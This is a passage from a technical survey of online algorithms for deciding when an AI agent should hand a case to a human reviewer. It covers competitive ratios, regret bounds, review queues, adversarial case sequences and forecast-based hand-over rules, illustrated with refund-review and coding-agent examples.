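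Both bounds apply only to policies that pick a threshold and keep it. Another randomized policy, which Ma and colleagues credit to Han and co-authors, guarantees half the optimum, the most any policy can guarantee. It flips a fair coin. On heads, it accepts every review that fits. On tails, it accepts every review that fits, but only starting with the first review that would not have fit on heads. If everything fits on heads, the policy is optimal half the time. Otherwise, the two outcomes together fill more than one day, so their average is more than half a day.

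Ma and colleagues still argue for thresholds, because a customer can exploit the cleverer policy. A customer rejected on tails could keep submitting the same request until the policy starts accepting, whereas resubmitting achieves nothing under a fixed threshold.

They also tested their thresholds in simulations using a department store chain's real stock orders for 974 products. First come, first served performed best on average, though the data were biased in its favour because they excluded orders that the store could not fill. Random thresholds did best when each policy was judged on its own worst products, which is what a worst-case guarantee should achieve.

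All of this depends on some link between a review's length and the harm it prevents. If both can vary freely, even a randomized algorithm cannot guarantee a constant ratio. Ma and colleagues credit this result to Marchetti-Spaccamela and Vercellis.

### Harm caught and harm missed

A shop owner may care more about the harm that gets through than about the harm the clerk catches. Even a good ratio for harm caught puts only a weak limit on how much gets through.

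Suppose one review is available, stakes lie between $1 and $1,000, and two requests arrive, the first with a stake of $1 and the second with a stake of $1,000. The planner reviews the second and misses $1. With probability 12.6 percent, the random threshold is exactly $1, and the policy reviews the first request and misses $1,000. Otherwise it reviews the second, as the planner does.

| | Planner | Random threshold (expected) | Ratio |
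|---|---|---|---|
| Harm caught | $1,000 | $874 | 1.14 |
| Harm missed | $1 | $127 | 127 |

The policy looks excellent by one measure and terrible by the other. Minimizing the ratio for harm missed directly would not help, because it leads to always reviewing the first request, which is a bad rule for almost any shop. If only one request arrives, the planner reviews it and misses nothing, so any policy with a finite ratio must review it too. When a $1,000 request follows a $1 one, that policy misses a thousand times as much as the planner. The best achievable ratio is therefore *U*/*L*, and always reviewing the first request achieves it.

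*The Online Pause and Resume Problem* (2023) describes a related asymmetry in price search. As *k* grows, the best deterministic ratio falls to roughly ln(*U*/*L*) for finding the *k* highest prices in a sequence, but stays near √(*U*/*L*) for finding the *k* lowest.

Regret, the difference in dollars between the policy and the planner, avoids the conflict because it is the same whether we count harm caught or harm missed. In the example, it is about $126 either way. A designer who worries about what gets through should therefore look at regret, alongside the harm that even the planner would miss. The two ratios disagree most when the clerk has almost enough time for every serious case, since the planner then misses very little.

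### Learning to defer on a budget

So far the agent has known each stake exactly. *Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints* (Reid, Sühr and colleagues, 2024) studies deferral itself, with a fixed consultation budget and an agent that must learn when a human would do better. Its guarantee bounds regret instead of a competitive ratio.

In their setup, each case has *d* measurable features. The expected quality of the human's decision, the expected quality of the model's decision and the expected amount of budget used by asking the human each depend on a weighted sum of those features. The policy is given the total budget *B* and the number of cases *T*, but not the weights. It receives the result of whichever decision it uses, and in one version it also receives the result the model would have had on the cases that went to the human.

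The policy estimates the weights as it goes, using optimistic estimates for both the human and the model where data are scarce. It defers when the human's estimated advantage exceeds a multiplier times the estimated amount of budget the review will use. The multiplier rises when the policy uses the budget faster than an even pace and falls when it uses it more slowly, so it works like a threshold that adjusts to budget use. However, an even pace could work poorly on the hard distribution, where the stakes rise.

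The benchmark is the best fixed rule for someone who knows all the weights and the distribution of cases and has to stay within the budget only on average. If OPT is that rule's expected total reward, regret grows roughly as (OPT/*B* + 1) × *d*√*T*, ignoring logarithms and constants. The loss per case therefore shrinks over time, but it is larger when the budget is small.

The theorem also requires *B* to exceed about √*d* × *T*^(3/4). With 20 features and 50,000 cases, that is about 15,000 consultations at the maximum cost. Reid and colleagues used a budget of 8,000 in a simulation of this size, and regret still grew more slowly than the number of cases. This doesn't contradict the condition, which leaves out constant factors, but a shop that can review only one case in a hundred should not rely on this theorem.

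The policy was also tested on recorded human decisions. In one dataset, 396 people had each solved ten packing puzzles, and the "model" was a simple algorithm that did about as well on average but succeeded on different puzzles. With no budget limit, choosing between them gave clearly better results than using either alone. Regret grew at about *T*^(2/3) instead of the predicted √*T*, perhaps because harder puzzles also had noisier results, which the theorem's assumptions exclude. Tighter budgets raised regret substantially, since the policy had fewer chances to learn what people were good at.

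The other dataset had 28,997 classifications of distorted images by 145 people, and reviews were limited by the time they took. The policy did much worse with the weaker image model and a limit of a quarter of the total time. People were often better than that model, so the right strategy was to ask them as often as possible. But some people took far longer than others, and the policy could not predict who would be slow.

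Reid and colleagues motivate their work with data that shift over time, but their theorem assumes that cases keep coming from one distribution. They leave continual shifts to future work. They also mention algorithms for a general budgeted learning problem with adversarial inputs, whose competitive ratio against the best fixed policy grows with the logarithm of *T*. Applying those algorithms to human review would require further modelling.

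In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) call this the closest earlier work to their own, but object that the weighted-sum assumption is often too restrictive. Their method handles several experts without that assumption, but it limits how often the system consults experts during training rather than rationing reviews once the system is running. It matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40 percent of the consultations. Saketos and colleagues do ration reviews in a running system, but through a queue instead of a fixed budget.

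## What can be guaranteed when the AI's reliability is unknown?

When a clerk reviews a refund request, the shop gets a correct decision and learns whether the agent would have made the same one. When the agent settles a request alone, the shop may never learn whether the decision was right. In that case, reviews are the shop's only source of data on the agent's reliability. Researchers call this selective feedback. Each review costs money, and the feedback is delayed if requests wait in a queue for the clerk.

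Suppose a wrong decision costs $20, a right one costs nothing and a review costs $5. Requests of one type keep arriving, and the agent is right on a fixed but unknown share of them. Reviewing is worthwhile if that share is below 75 percent, because letting the agent act alone then costs more than $5 on average.

An obvious policy starts with a review, tracks the agent's average accuracy on reviewed requests, and continues reviewing only while that average is below 75 percent. If the agent's true accuracy is 60 percent, the first review has a 60 percent chance of finding a correct decision. If it does, the average is 100 percent, so the shop stops reviewing and never collects the data that would correct the estimate. Every later request then costs $8 on average instead of $5, a loss of $30,000 over 10,000 requests. An estimate that starts too low does much less harm, because the shop keeps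 reviewing and the estimate recovers.

### Why researchers bound regret

A competitive ratio isn't useful for choosing a policy in this example, as in the single-case game when the low stake approached zero. A right decision costs nothing, so a single $5 review of an agent that is always right makes the ratio infinite, and a policy must never review anything to keep it finite. Allowing an additive constant doesn't help on long streams, because it would cover only a fixed number of reviews however many requests arrived, and an opponent could place a long run of errors where a review was unlikely.

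A regret guarantee allows the policy some extra loss while it learns how accurate the agent is. If regret over *T* requests grows more slowly than *T*, the average extra loss per request shrinks towards zero. The benchmark is also easier to match than the offline optimum, because it is usually based on the agent's accuracy on each type of request, not on which decisions are wrong.

The two measures can give different assessments of a policy even with the same benchmark. If a policy costs $1,000 more than the benchmark, the ratio of their costs is 1.01 when the benchmark costs $100,000 but 101 when it costs $10. A regret bound is therefore most informative when even the benchmark loses a lot of money, and is a weak guarantee when the agent is so reliable that the benchmark costs almost nothing.

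### Can one policy have both guarantees?

For some online problems, no algorithm can provide both guarantees. *A Tale of Two Metrics* (Andrew, Barman and colleagues, 2015) studies problems where an algorithm picks a point in each round and incurs one cost for being there and another for moving from its last point. The paper proves that even with linear costs, no algorithm, randomized or not, can keep its competitive ratio below a constant while its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If the points lie on a line, an algorithm can come close, with regret that grows this slowly and a ratio that rises as slowly as the designer likes.

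The conflict depends on the shape of the costs. *Beyond Online Balanced Descent* (2019) shows that the impossibility disappears when each round's cost is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at least as sharply as some fixed parabola. The paper leaves open whether one algorithm can combine regret that grows slowly with a ratio of the best possible order. Other researchers compare the algorithm with a benchmark that may also move. *Best of Both Worlds Guarantees for Smoothed Online Quadratic Optimization* (2023) cites regret bounds of order √(*TL*) for this comparison, where *L* is the total distance the benchmark moves, and notes that these bounds require a bounded set of points.

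Daniely and Mansour (2019), in *Competitive ratio versus regret minimization*, obtain both guarantees for every metrical task system, in which switching between states adds to the loss. They combine an algorithm that has a known competitive ratio with others that have low regret. The combination loses almost nothing relative to the first algorithm, so it keeps that algorithm's ratio. Over any stretch of *n* rounds, its regret against the best fixed state grows only as about √*n*. The result requires an oblivious adversary.

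Their algorithm is given the cost of every state in a round before it chooses one. That could suit a long dispute in which the agent and the clerk pass control back and forth, if the shop can tell at each step what either would cost. For a refund request, the shop would have to know whether the agent's decision was right before deciding whether to check it. None of these four papers covers selective feedback, so a designer cannot apply their results to it directly.

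### Learning while reviews wait in a queue

Saketos and colleagues study a language model paired with a queue of experts who are always right, a setting that combines selective and delayed feedback. When deciding whether to defer a question, the policy uses only a confidence level from 1 to *K*, not the question or the answer. In the experiments, the model answers each question 20 times, and the level reflects how many of the 20 agree with the most common answer. A separate level for questions with no usable answer brings the total to 21.

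Each round has up to three costs:

- a holding cost for every question in the queue (0.03 in the experiments)
- a review cost if the policy defers (0.25)
- an error cost if the policy uses a wrong answer (1)

The queue holds at most eight questions, and the experts can finish one in 35 percent of rounds.

If the model's accuracy at each level were known, the best policy would defer whenever that accuracy was below

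1 − (marginal cost of deferring)/(error cost).

The marginal cost is the review plus all the extra waiting that one more question causes, so the threshold falls as the queue grows. The threshold is easiest to calculate in the last round, because no later question can join the queue. If *b* questions are already waiting, deferring another adds (*b* + 1)/0.35 − 1 rounds of waiting on average. With the costs from the experiments, this gives the following thresholds.

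| Questions already waiting | Average extra waiting | Defer if accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 rounds | 69% |
| 1 | 4.7 rounds | 61% |
| 3 | 10.4 rounds | 44% |
| 5 | 16.1 rounds | 27% |
| 7 | 21.9 rounds | 9% |

When seven questions are waiting, the best policy uses the AI's answer even if it has only a 10 percent chance of being right. The thresholds for using an answer are no higher in earlier rounds, because a longer queue also delays questions that the policy defers later.

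The accuracies are not known, so the algorithm, KL-PBD (for "pessimistic Bellman deferral"), replaces them with cautious estimates. In each round it does the following:

1. For each confidence level, it counts the completed reviews, *n*, and the share *h* of them in which the model was right.
2. It lowers *h* to the smallest accuracy *q* for which *n* × kl(*h*, *q*) ≤ ln *T* + ln ln *T*. Before any review, the estimate is 0.
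3. It calculates the best threshold for the current queue as if the lowered estimates were true.
4. It defers if the estimate for the current question's level is below the threshold.

Here *T* is the number of rounds, and kl(*h*, *q*) = *h* ln(*h*/*q*) + (1 − *h*) ln[(1 − *h*)/(1 − *q*)]. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the algorithm the first part of its name. It measures how poorly an accuracy of *q* fits an observed share of *h*.

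In the shop's example, with 10,000 requests and no queue, one lucky review no longer ends the reviewing. Even an agent that makes no mistakes needs 40 correct decisions before the estimate reaches 75 percent, and an agent with 60 percent accuracy would almost never get 40 right in a row.

The drawback is that the shop also keeps reviewing good agents. An agent with 90 percent accuracy needs roughly 158 reviews to pass, and each wastes $3, or about $470 in total. An agent with 80 percent accuracy needs about 1,630 reviews, which waste $1 each.

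When deferred questions wait in a queue, underestimating the model's reliability can also make the algorithm less likely to defer. It predicts more deferrals later, so it overestimates the congestion that deferring the current question would cause. It may then use an answer that the benchmark would have sent for review.

### How fast the regret grows

The smaller the gap between an agent's accuracy and the threshold, the more reviews it takes to detect. The gap is 15 percentage points for the first agent and 5 for the second. The number of reviews needed is roughly proportional to ln *T* divided by the square of the gap. Each needless review wastes an amount proportional to the gap, so the total waste grows as ln *T* divided by the gap.

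If the gap is tiny, the policy may never identify the better choice, but each wrong choice then adds little loss. Suppose each of *K* levels receives *T*/*K* questions. The loss at one level is at most about the gap times *T*/*K*, and also at most about ln *T* divided by the gap. The worst case is the gap at which these two limits are equal, where the total loss over all levels is about √(*KT* ln *T*).

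This rough calculation ignores the queue, but Saketos and colleagues prove similar bounds with the queue included. Regret is of order *K* ln *T*/*γ* if every accuracy stays at least *γ* away from the thresholds, and of order √(*KT*), up to logarithmic factors, in the worst case. They also prove that for any algorithm that performs reasonably well whatever the accuracies, regret must in general grow as ln *T* and rise as the gaps between the accuracies and the thresholds shrink. No algorithm can improve on √(*KT*) in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors.

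However, the constants in the bound are large. With the costs from the experiments and 100,000 questions split equally among the 21 levels, the explicit worst-case bound is about 22,800, or 0.23 per question, which is nearly the cost of reviewing every question. The theorem is therefore more useful for describing how regret grows over a very long run than for limiting the cost of a run of 100,000 questions.

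### Tests on mathematics and medical questions

The experiments used two small language models from the Qwen family and three sets of questions: GSM8K (school mathematics), NuminaMath (harder mathematics problems) and MedMCQA (multiple-choice medical questions). Saketos and colleagues measured each model's accuracy at every confidence level, then drew 100,000 questions at random from each set and repeated this 100 times. The accuracies were therefore fixed, as the theorems require.

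On the mathematics questions, agreement among the 20 answers was a useful guide to accuracy. A policy that used the share of agreeing answers as the probability of being right, without learning from reviews, was competitive with KL-PBD. On MedMCQA, agreement was almost uninformative. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79 percent of the time and the smaller one 68 percent. The same policy had 20 to 65 times the regret of KL-PBD+, a less cautious variant of KL-PBD.

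KL-PBD+ had the lowest regret for all six combinations of model and question set. Its regret was sometimes a quarter of KL-PBD's, so KL-PBD was more pessimistic than it needed to be in these tests. A version that used plain averages got stuck, like the shop that stopped reviewing too early. Policies that ignored the queue generally did much worse when reviews took time.

A change in the model's accuracy would be far more serious than any of this. Once KL-PBD's estimate for a level is safely above the threshold, the algorithm stops reviewing at that level, so the estimate never changes again. If a fraud ring then found a type of claim that the agent wrongly approves with high confidence, no review would reveal it.

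### Surges in arrivals and shortages of reviewers

Demand for reviews can also change without warning. Facebook reported about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers in 2023, according to *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024). In the paper's model, the number of posts of each type and the number of reviewers may vary arbitrarily over time, and the platform has no forecast of either. The harm a post does is drawn from a fixed distribution for its type, and reviewers always judge it correctly. Each post matters for a limited time, and the AI's decision to keep or remove it stands during that time unless a reviewer reverses it.

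If the platform knows the harm distributions, the policy sends a post for review when

*βrℓ* ≥ number of posts of the same type already waiting.

Here *ℓ* is the post's lifetime in periods, *r* is the expected loss per period if nobody reviews it, and *β* is 1/√(*K* × longest lifetime) for *K* types of post. If there is one type, with *ℓ* = 10,000 and *r* = 1, the queue stops growing at about 100 posts. If one post arrives per period and the reviewers finish one every two periods, a post waits about 200 periods, or 2 percent of its lifetime. If the platform instead sent every post for review, the queue would grow until reviews came too late to matter.

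The policy's average regret per period is of order *w*√(*Kℓ*) when *ℓ* is large, whereas reviewing everything or nothing can have an average regret of order *ℓ*. The benchmark loses nothing from waiting, but it must fit its reviews into the available capacity within windows of at most *w* periods. Because real reviews involve waiting, the policy's average regret, unlike KL-PBD's, does not shrink to zero over time. Lykouris and Weng prove that no deterministic policy can avoid an average regret of order √*ℓ*.

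When the platform has to learn the harm distributions, it is not enough to assume the largest plausible loss for each type, an approach that resembles KL-PBD's pessimism. In one of Lykouris and Weng's examples, half of text posts and 95 percent of videos are harmful, but a video's lifetime is only 1/96 as long as a text post's. The text queue is always longer, so the reviewers almost certainly never see a video, and the platform, with no data on videos, keeps them all. To prevent this, Lykouris and Weng add a separate queue with room for one post whose type the platform cannot yet classify confidently, and reviewers take that post first.

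This model allows for a sudden flood of posts but assumes that each type stays equally harmful. A fraud ring that made an ordinary-looking type of claim more harmful would violate that assumption.

### When an adversary picks the cases

Réveillard, Proutiere and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, show how much depends on how the cases are chosen. Their agent sorts queries into categories and learns the correct category only when it calls an expert. In a simple version for the shop, suppose the clerk approves every claim below a certain amount and refuses every claim above it, but the agent does not know the cut-off. If the clerk has approved a $40 claim and refused a $90 one, the agent needs help only with claims between those amounts. When claims arrive at random, this uncertain range shrinks quickly, and the agent needs fewer than twenty reviews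 on average to handle 10,000 claims without a mistake.

The general algorithm represents each query as a point with *d* coordinates and assumes that each category occupies a convex region. It acts alone only when a new point lies inside the convex hull of points that the expert has already placed in one category, so it never makes a mistake. Its regret is of order (ln *T*)^*d*. In high dimensions, the hulls cover almost nothing until the number of queries is exponential in *d*. The text representations in the experiments have between 784 and 4,096 coordinates, and the researchers used a variant there that guesses more readily. It had the lowest regret of the methods they compared on sorting questions into 1,103 groups, but they have not proved a bound for it.

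An adversary can place every claim inside the range where the cut-off might still lie, however narrow that range becomes. It draws the cut-off at random, then always submits the midpoint of the range, starting with $500, then $250 or $750, and so on. Even if the clerk has reviewed every earlier claim, the next one is equally likely to fall on either side of the cut-off. A guess therefore costs $10 on average and a review costs $5, so any deterministic policy loses at least $5 per claim on average. By Yao's principle, every randomized policy has a cut-off on which its average loss is at least as large. The benchmark policy is given the cut-off and loses nothing, so regret grows in proportion to the number of claims. The adversary is oblivious, because the claims depend only on the cut-off, not on the policy's decisions.

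Dang and colleagues prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, *T*, even when an adversary chooses the cases. Their learning problem is easier because the policy gets feedback on whether its own answers were right. It gets no feedback on the options it didn't choose, so it chooses at random half the time at first, then gradually less often.

Their result also requires a single linear rule with limited weights to achieve the lowest possible loss in every round, under the loss function that the algorithm minimizes. The midpoint strategy violates this condition because its claims fall close to the cut-off on both sides, and a rule with limited weights cannot change sharply enough between them.

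Under these conditions, regret against the best fixed linear rule is of order *T*^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million cases, ignoring constants. Dang and colleagues improve this to √*T*, or 1,000, if one option scores far above the rest in every round. Their definitions imply that this option must be one of the model's own answers, and that every available expert must cost nearly as much as a mistake. With 10,000 cases, an expert's expected cost would have to be about 99 percent of a mistake's. The faster rate therefore applies only where deferring is hardly ever worthwhile.

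### A guarantee against any sequence

The midpoint strategy needs ever finer distinctions, so if claims are in whole cents up to $1,000, it can last at most 17 claims. An agent that has to choose among finitely many rules therefore has a better chance, and *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) proves a guarantee for that case. The guarantee holds even if the adversary chooses each case and its correct answer after seeing everything the agent has done so far, and the agent learns the correct answer only when it defers.

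The policy starts with *N* rules, each of which either answers or defers on each case. One of them always defers. The policy discards a rule as soon as a review shows that it gave a wrong answer. When the remaining rules agree on a case, the policy follows them. When they disagree, it defers with probability *p* and otherwise gives one of the remaining rules' answers.

The adversary has to fix each case before the policy randomly decides whether to review it, so it cannot place errors only in the cases that escape review. A bad rule makes about 1/*p* mistakes on average before a review catches it, which limits the expected number of mistakes to *N*/*p*. The random reviews add at most *pT* to the expected number of reviews. With *N* = 10 rules, *T* = 1,000,000 cases and *p* = √(*N*/*T*), or 0.32 percent, both limits are about 3,200. Gangrade and colleagues also prove a bound that holds with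 high probability, but its constants are much larger. At 99 percent confidence, it allows more than 200,000 mistakes.

A designer can choose a different balance between mistakes and reviews. If the policy lets mistakes grow as *T*^*μ*, it can keep the extra reviews to about *T*^(1−*μ*). No policy can achieve a better combination of growth rates, even when the cases are random.

The benchmark is the rule that makes no mistakes on the actual sequence and defers least often. If every rule that ever acts alone makes at least one mistake, only the rule that always defers meets this standard. The bound on mistakes still holds, but the policy may send every case to a human. A harmless error rate of one in a thousand could cause this.

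The table compares five published guarantees for systems that defer or abstain. Only the one from Gangrade and colleagues holds for fully adversarial inputs and answers, and it bounds mistakes and extra reviews, not a competitive ratio. The guarantees use different benchmarks, so a bound that grows more slowly does not by itself mean a better policy.

| Work | Inputs | Correct answers | Reviewers | Benchmark | Guarantee (main terms) |
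|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saketos and colleagues | Random, from a fixed distribution | Random, with fixed accuracy at each confidence level | Always right, with a queue | Best policy that knows the accuracies and faces the same queue | Regret of order *K* ln *T*/*γ*, or √(*KT*) at worst |
| Lykouris and Weng | Arrival rates and reviewer numbers vary arbitrarily | Random, with a fixed distribution for each type | Always right, with a queue | Planner who knows the rates and loses nothing from waiting | Average regret per period of order *w*√(*Kℓ*) |
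| Dang and colleagues | Arbitrary, but fixed in advance | Random, from a fixed rule | Several, who may err or be unavailable | Best fixed linear rule | Regret of order *T*^(2/3), or √*T* under a strict condition |
| Réveillard and colleagues | Random, from a fixed distribution | Fixed by unknown convex regions | Always right, immediate | Knows every correct answer | Regret of order (ln *T*)^*d* |
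| Gangrade and colleagues | Arbitrary, and may react to the policy | Arbitrary, and may react to the policy | Always right, immediate | Best error-free rule from a finite list | About *T*^*μ* mistakes and *T*^(1−*μ*) extra reviews |

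## Can forecasts of risk improve on the worst case?

The hand-over policies described so far use only what a task has already cost. Most systems also have some forecast, such as the AI's confidence or an estimate of how long the task will take. Researchers call policies that use a forecast without assuming it is correct "algorithms with predictions" or "learning-augmented algorithms".

A forecast that could be arbitrarily wrong cannot lower the best worst-case ratio, because an opponent can always supply a useless one. But it can lower the ratio when it is right. Researchers therefore give a policy that uses forecasts two competitive ratios: its consistency, when the forecast is exact, and its robustness, when the forecast may be anything. The survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that robustness may be higher than the best ratio without a forecast.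 Designers often accept that in exchange for better consistency.

The theorems below are about ski rental and price search. They apply to human review only under the assumptions listed earlier for hand-overs and for single reviews. The dollar figures come from worked examples.

### How far to trust a forecast of length

Suppose a coding agent's mistakes cost $1 per step, and bringing in an engineer costs $100. Without a forecast, the best fixed rule hands over when the accumulated cost reaches about $100, which limits the total to about twice the optimum. If the agent fully trusted a forecast of 300 steps, it would call the engineer at once, which costs 100 times the optimum if the task would have ended after one step. If it fully trusted a forecast of 20 steps, it would never call the engineer, and its cost could exceed the optimum by any factor if the task ran long enough.

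We can limit the damage by restricting when the policy may hand over. Let *T* be the accumulated cost at hand-over, ignoring rounding to whole steps.

- If *T* is at most *B*, the worst task ends just after the hand-over. The policy's cost is *T* + *B* and the optimum is *T*, so the ratio is 1 + *B*/*T*. This is at most *r* when *T* is at least *B*/(*r* − 1).
- If *T* is at least *B*, the worst task outlasts the hand-over. The policy's cost is *T* + *B* and the optimum is *B*, so the ratio is 1 + *T*/*B*. This is at most *r* when *T* is at most *B*(*r* − 1).

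For *r* ≥ 2, a fixed rule is therefore *r*-robust exactly when it hands over between *B*/(*r* − 1) and *B*(*r* − 1), as Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi (2025) observe in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms*. The forecast only determines when the handover happens within this window.

If the forecast is below *B*, the policy can wait until *B* or later, and it matches the optimum when the forecast is exact. If the forecast is very long, the best time to defer is the start of the window. The cost is then *B*/(*r* − 1) + *B*, while the optimum is *B*, so the best consistency is *r*/(*r* − 1). For *r* = 3, the window runs from *B*/2 to 2*B* ($50 to $200 for the coding agent), and the best consistency is 1.5.

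*Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (Wei and Zhang, 2020) gives a short proof that no deterministic policy can do better. When the forecast is for a very long task, a policy with consistency 1 + *λ*, where *λ* is below 1, must hand over by the time the cost reaches *λB*. An opponent can end the task at that moment, which makes the ratio at least 1 + 1/*λ*. This is the same trade-off, with *λ* = 1/(*r* − 1).

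Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the forecast is right. When it correctly predicts a long task, handing over at $50 instead of $100 saves $50. When it is wrong, handing over early can waste up to $100, because the task might have ended at $50. Handing over early is therefore guaranteed to avoid a loss on average only if at least two thirds of the "long" forecasts are correct.

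### The randomized trade-off

Randomizing gives better consistency for the same robustness. After a forecast of a long task, the policy draws its hand-over time from the usual exponential density, cut off at *λB*. With time *x* measured in units of *B*, the density is e^*x*/(e^*λ* − 1) for *x* between 0 and *λ*.

The same integral as before gives an expected cost of *t*/(1 − e^(−*λ*)) for a task of length *t* up to *λ*, and *λ*/(1 − e^(−*λ*)) for any longer task. The robustness is therefore 1/(1 − e^(−*λ*)) and the consistency is *λ*/(1 − e^(−*λ*)). For a robustness of 3, *λ* is about 0.405, so the engineer takes over within the first $41, and the consistency is 1.216.

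| Robustness | Deterministic hand-over window | Best deterministic consistency | Best randomized consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.582 | none | none | 1.582 |
| 2 | *B* only | 2 | 1.386 |
| 3 | *B*/2 to 2*B* | 1.5 | 1.216 |
| 5 | *B*/4 to 4*B* | 1.25 | 1.116 |
| 11 | *B*/10 to 10*B* | 1.1 | 1.048 |

Wei and Zhang prove that a policy with robustness *γ* must have consistency of at least *γ* ln(1 + 1/(*γ* − 1)), which is the same curve. The robustness and consistency requirements are both linear inequalities in the hand-over probabilities, so Wei and Zhang analyse the resulting linear program instead of using Yao's principle.

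The averaging argument behind Yao's principle gives the same bound when steps are small. Suppose the policy has a robustness of 3 and the forecast is 300 steps. For the first 40.5 steps, the task ends at a constant rate, as it would if its length were exponential with mean 100. If it has not ended by then, which has probability 2/3, it lasts the full 300 steps. Every deterministic policy has an expected cost of at least $100 on this distribution.

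Tasks that end early contribute only about $6.30 to the average optimum, so a policy with robustness 3 can spend at most $18.90 on them. The remaining $81.10 must come from tasks that match the forecast. These make up two thirds of all tasks, so the policy's expected cost on each is at least $121.60, compared with an optimum of $100.

This argument applies only to forecasts of at least (1 + *λ*)*B*, or about 141 steps. Kim and Fan (2026), in *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice*, find essentially the same cut-off. For shorter forecasts, they show that the standard randomized policy is not optimal and derive a better one.

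### When a small error is expensive

Consistency and robustness are each a worst case over all possible forecasts. In *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, Li, Christianson and Li (2025) calculate both for each forecast separately and prove that the standard policies for ski rental can be improved.

For example, when the forecast is 120 steps, the standard rule with *r* = 3 hands over at $50. Its ratio is then 1.5 if the forecast is exact and 3 at worst. A rule that waits until just after step 120 costs $120 if the forecast is exact, for a ratio of 1.2. Its worst ratio is 2.2, so it is better by both measures.

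However, if the task lasts 121 steps instead of 120, the second rule calls the engineer just before the task ends. The cost jumps to $220, which is already the worst case. Benomar and Perchet call a policy brittle if its ratio can reach the robustness bound however small the forecast error is. A policy is smooth if its ratio instead rises gradually with the error.

One remedy is to leave a margin for forecast error. Li and colleagues define *ε*-consistency, the worst ratio when the forecast is off by no more than *ε*, and apply it to price search. For the coding agent, leaving a margin by waiting until $130 keeps the ratio at or below 1.3 for errors of up to ten steps, and raises the worst ratio overall only from 2.2 to 2.3.

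The standard hand-over rule is already smooth if it waits until *B*/*λ* after a short forecast. Benomar and Perchet prove that its ratio is then at most

1 + *λ* + (1 + *λ*) × (forecast error)/(offline optimum).

With *λ* = 0.5 and an optimum of $100, an error of ten steps allows a ratio of 1.65. This smoothness makes some large errors more expensive. If the forecast is 95 steps and the task lasts 105, waiting until $200 to hand over costs $105, while handing over at $100 costs $200. But if the forecast is 20 steps and the task lasts 1,000, waiting until $200 costs $300, while handing over at $100 still costs $200. A designer therefore has to judge whether near misses or gross errors are more likely. Angelopoulos and colleagues let the designer express this judgement by assigning a weight to each size of error. Their method then finds the hand-over time whose ratio stays closest to that of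 an ideal *r*-robust policy.

Brittleness is worse when the agent has only one review to use. Suppose stakes range from $1 to $1,024 and a leftover review still catches $1. The best fixed threshold then has a ratio of 32. With a forecast of the day's highest stake, the consistency and robustness of the best deterministic policies multiply to 1,024, as with a consistency of 8 and a robustness of 128. One such policy sets its threshold at $128 whenever the forecast is $128 or more. If the forecast is $128 but the highest stake is actually $127.99, the policy doesn't use its review on that case and catches only $1.

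In *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search*, Benomar, Croissant and colleagues (2025) fix this without weakening either guarantee. Their threshold is about $22 for a forecast of $128 and rises steadily to $128 for a forecast of $1,024. If the forecast is wrong by a factor of *f*, the ratio is at most 8*f*^(4/3), or about 20 when the forecast is half or double the true figure. They prove that no deterministic policy with the same consistency and robustness can have a smaller exponent.

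### Calibrated probabilities

A system might forecast the probability *v* that a task will cost more than *B* if left alone, instead of forecasting the task's length. The forecast is calibrated if 90 percent of the tasks given a probability of 90 percent do cost more than *B*, and likewise for every other probability. Shen, Vitercik and Wikum (2025), in *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions*, work out the best hand-over time for such a forecast.

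If the policy hands over at some *k* below *B*, its ratio is at most 1 + *k*/*B* on a long task and 1 + *B*/*k* on a short one. The average ratio is therefore at most

1 + *vk*/*B* + (1 − *v*)*B*/*k*,

which is smallest at *k* = *B*√((1 − *v*)/*v*), where it equals 1 + 2√(*v*(1 − *v*)). Waiting until *B* gives at most 1 + *v*, which is lower when *v* is below 80 percent. At 90 percent, for example, the policy hands over at a third of *B* and its average ratio is at most 1.6. The bound is highest at 80 percent, where it reaches 1.8. Shen and colleagues prove that for every deterministic policy and every *v*, some distribution of tasks brings the average ratio arbitrarily close to this bound.

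When the forecast probability is between about 58 and 91 percent, using a calibrated forecast this way gives a worse bound than the random policy, which guarantees 1.582 without a forecast.

The bound is also an average over tasks like those used to check the calibration. If the forecast gives a 100 percent chance that a task will be long, the policy hands over at once, so its robustness has no limit. Shen and colleagues therefore let the designer assume some calibration error, which delays the earliest hand-over. An assumed error of 10 percentage points brings the robustness down to about 4.3. If the forecast is in fact perfectly calibrated, assuming this error raises the bound at *v* = 90 percent only from 1.6 to 1.63.

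An AI system's confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy, as it was in the medical tests by Saketos and colleagues, so a designer still has to measure how well that confidence is calibrated. Free-form text, such as a language model's remark that a task looks easy, is even harder to use. Zhao and colleagues point out that such text has no standard measure of error, so these theorems do not apply until someone converts it into a defined quantity.

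### Forecasts of the whole distribution

Reducing a forecast to a single number can discard its most useful information. In an example from Kim and Fan, converted here to dollars, the engineer costs $90, half the tasks last 60 steps and half last 180. The standard rule with a robustness of 4 would hand over at either $30 or $270, and both average $120 per task. Waiting for exactly 60 steps averages $105, because any task that continues past that point will last 180 steps.

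The Clamp Policy finds the best hand-over time for the forecast distribution. If that time falls outside the robustness window, the policy moves it to the nearest edge. The policy therefore has the same worst-case guarantee as any other rule that hands over inside the window, even if an adversary supplies the forecast.

They also give a randomized version, which puts as much probability as the robustness limit allows on the hand-over times with the lowest forecast cost. In calculations with *B* = 50 and a robustness of 1.7, its expected cost was 4 percent above that of the best fixed rule when tasks lasted either 30 or 120 steps, compared with 24 percent for an adapted single-number policy. When task lengths were spread evenly from 1 to 200, the figures were 33 and 35 percent, so the gain depends heavily on how task lengths are distributed.

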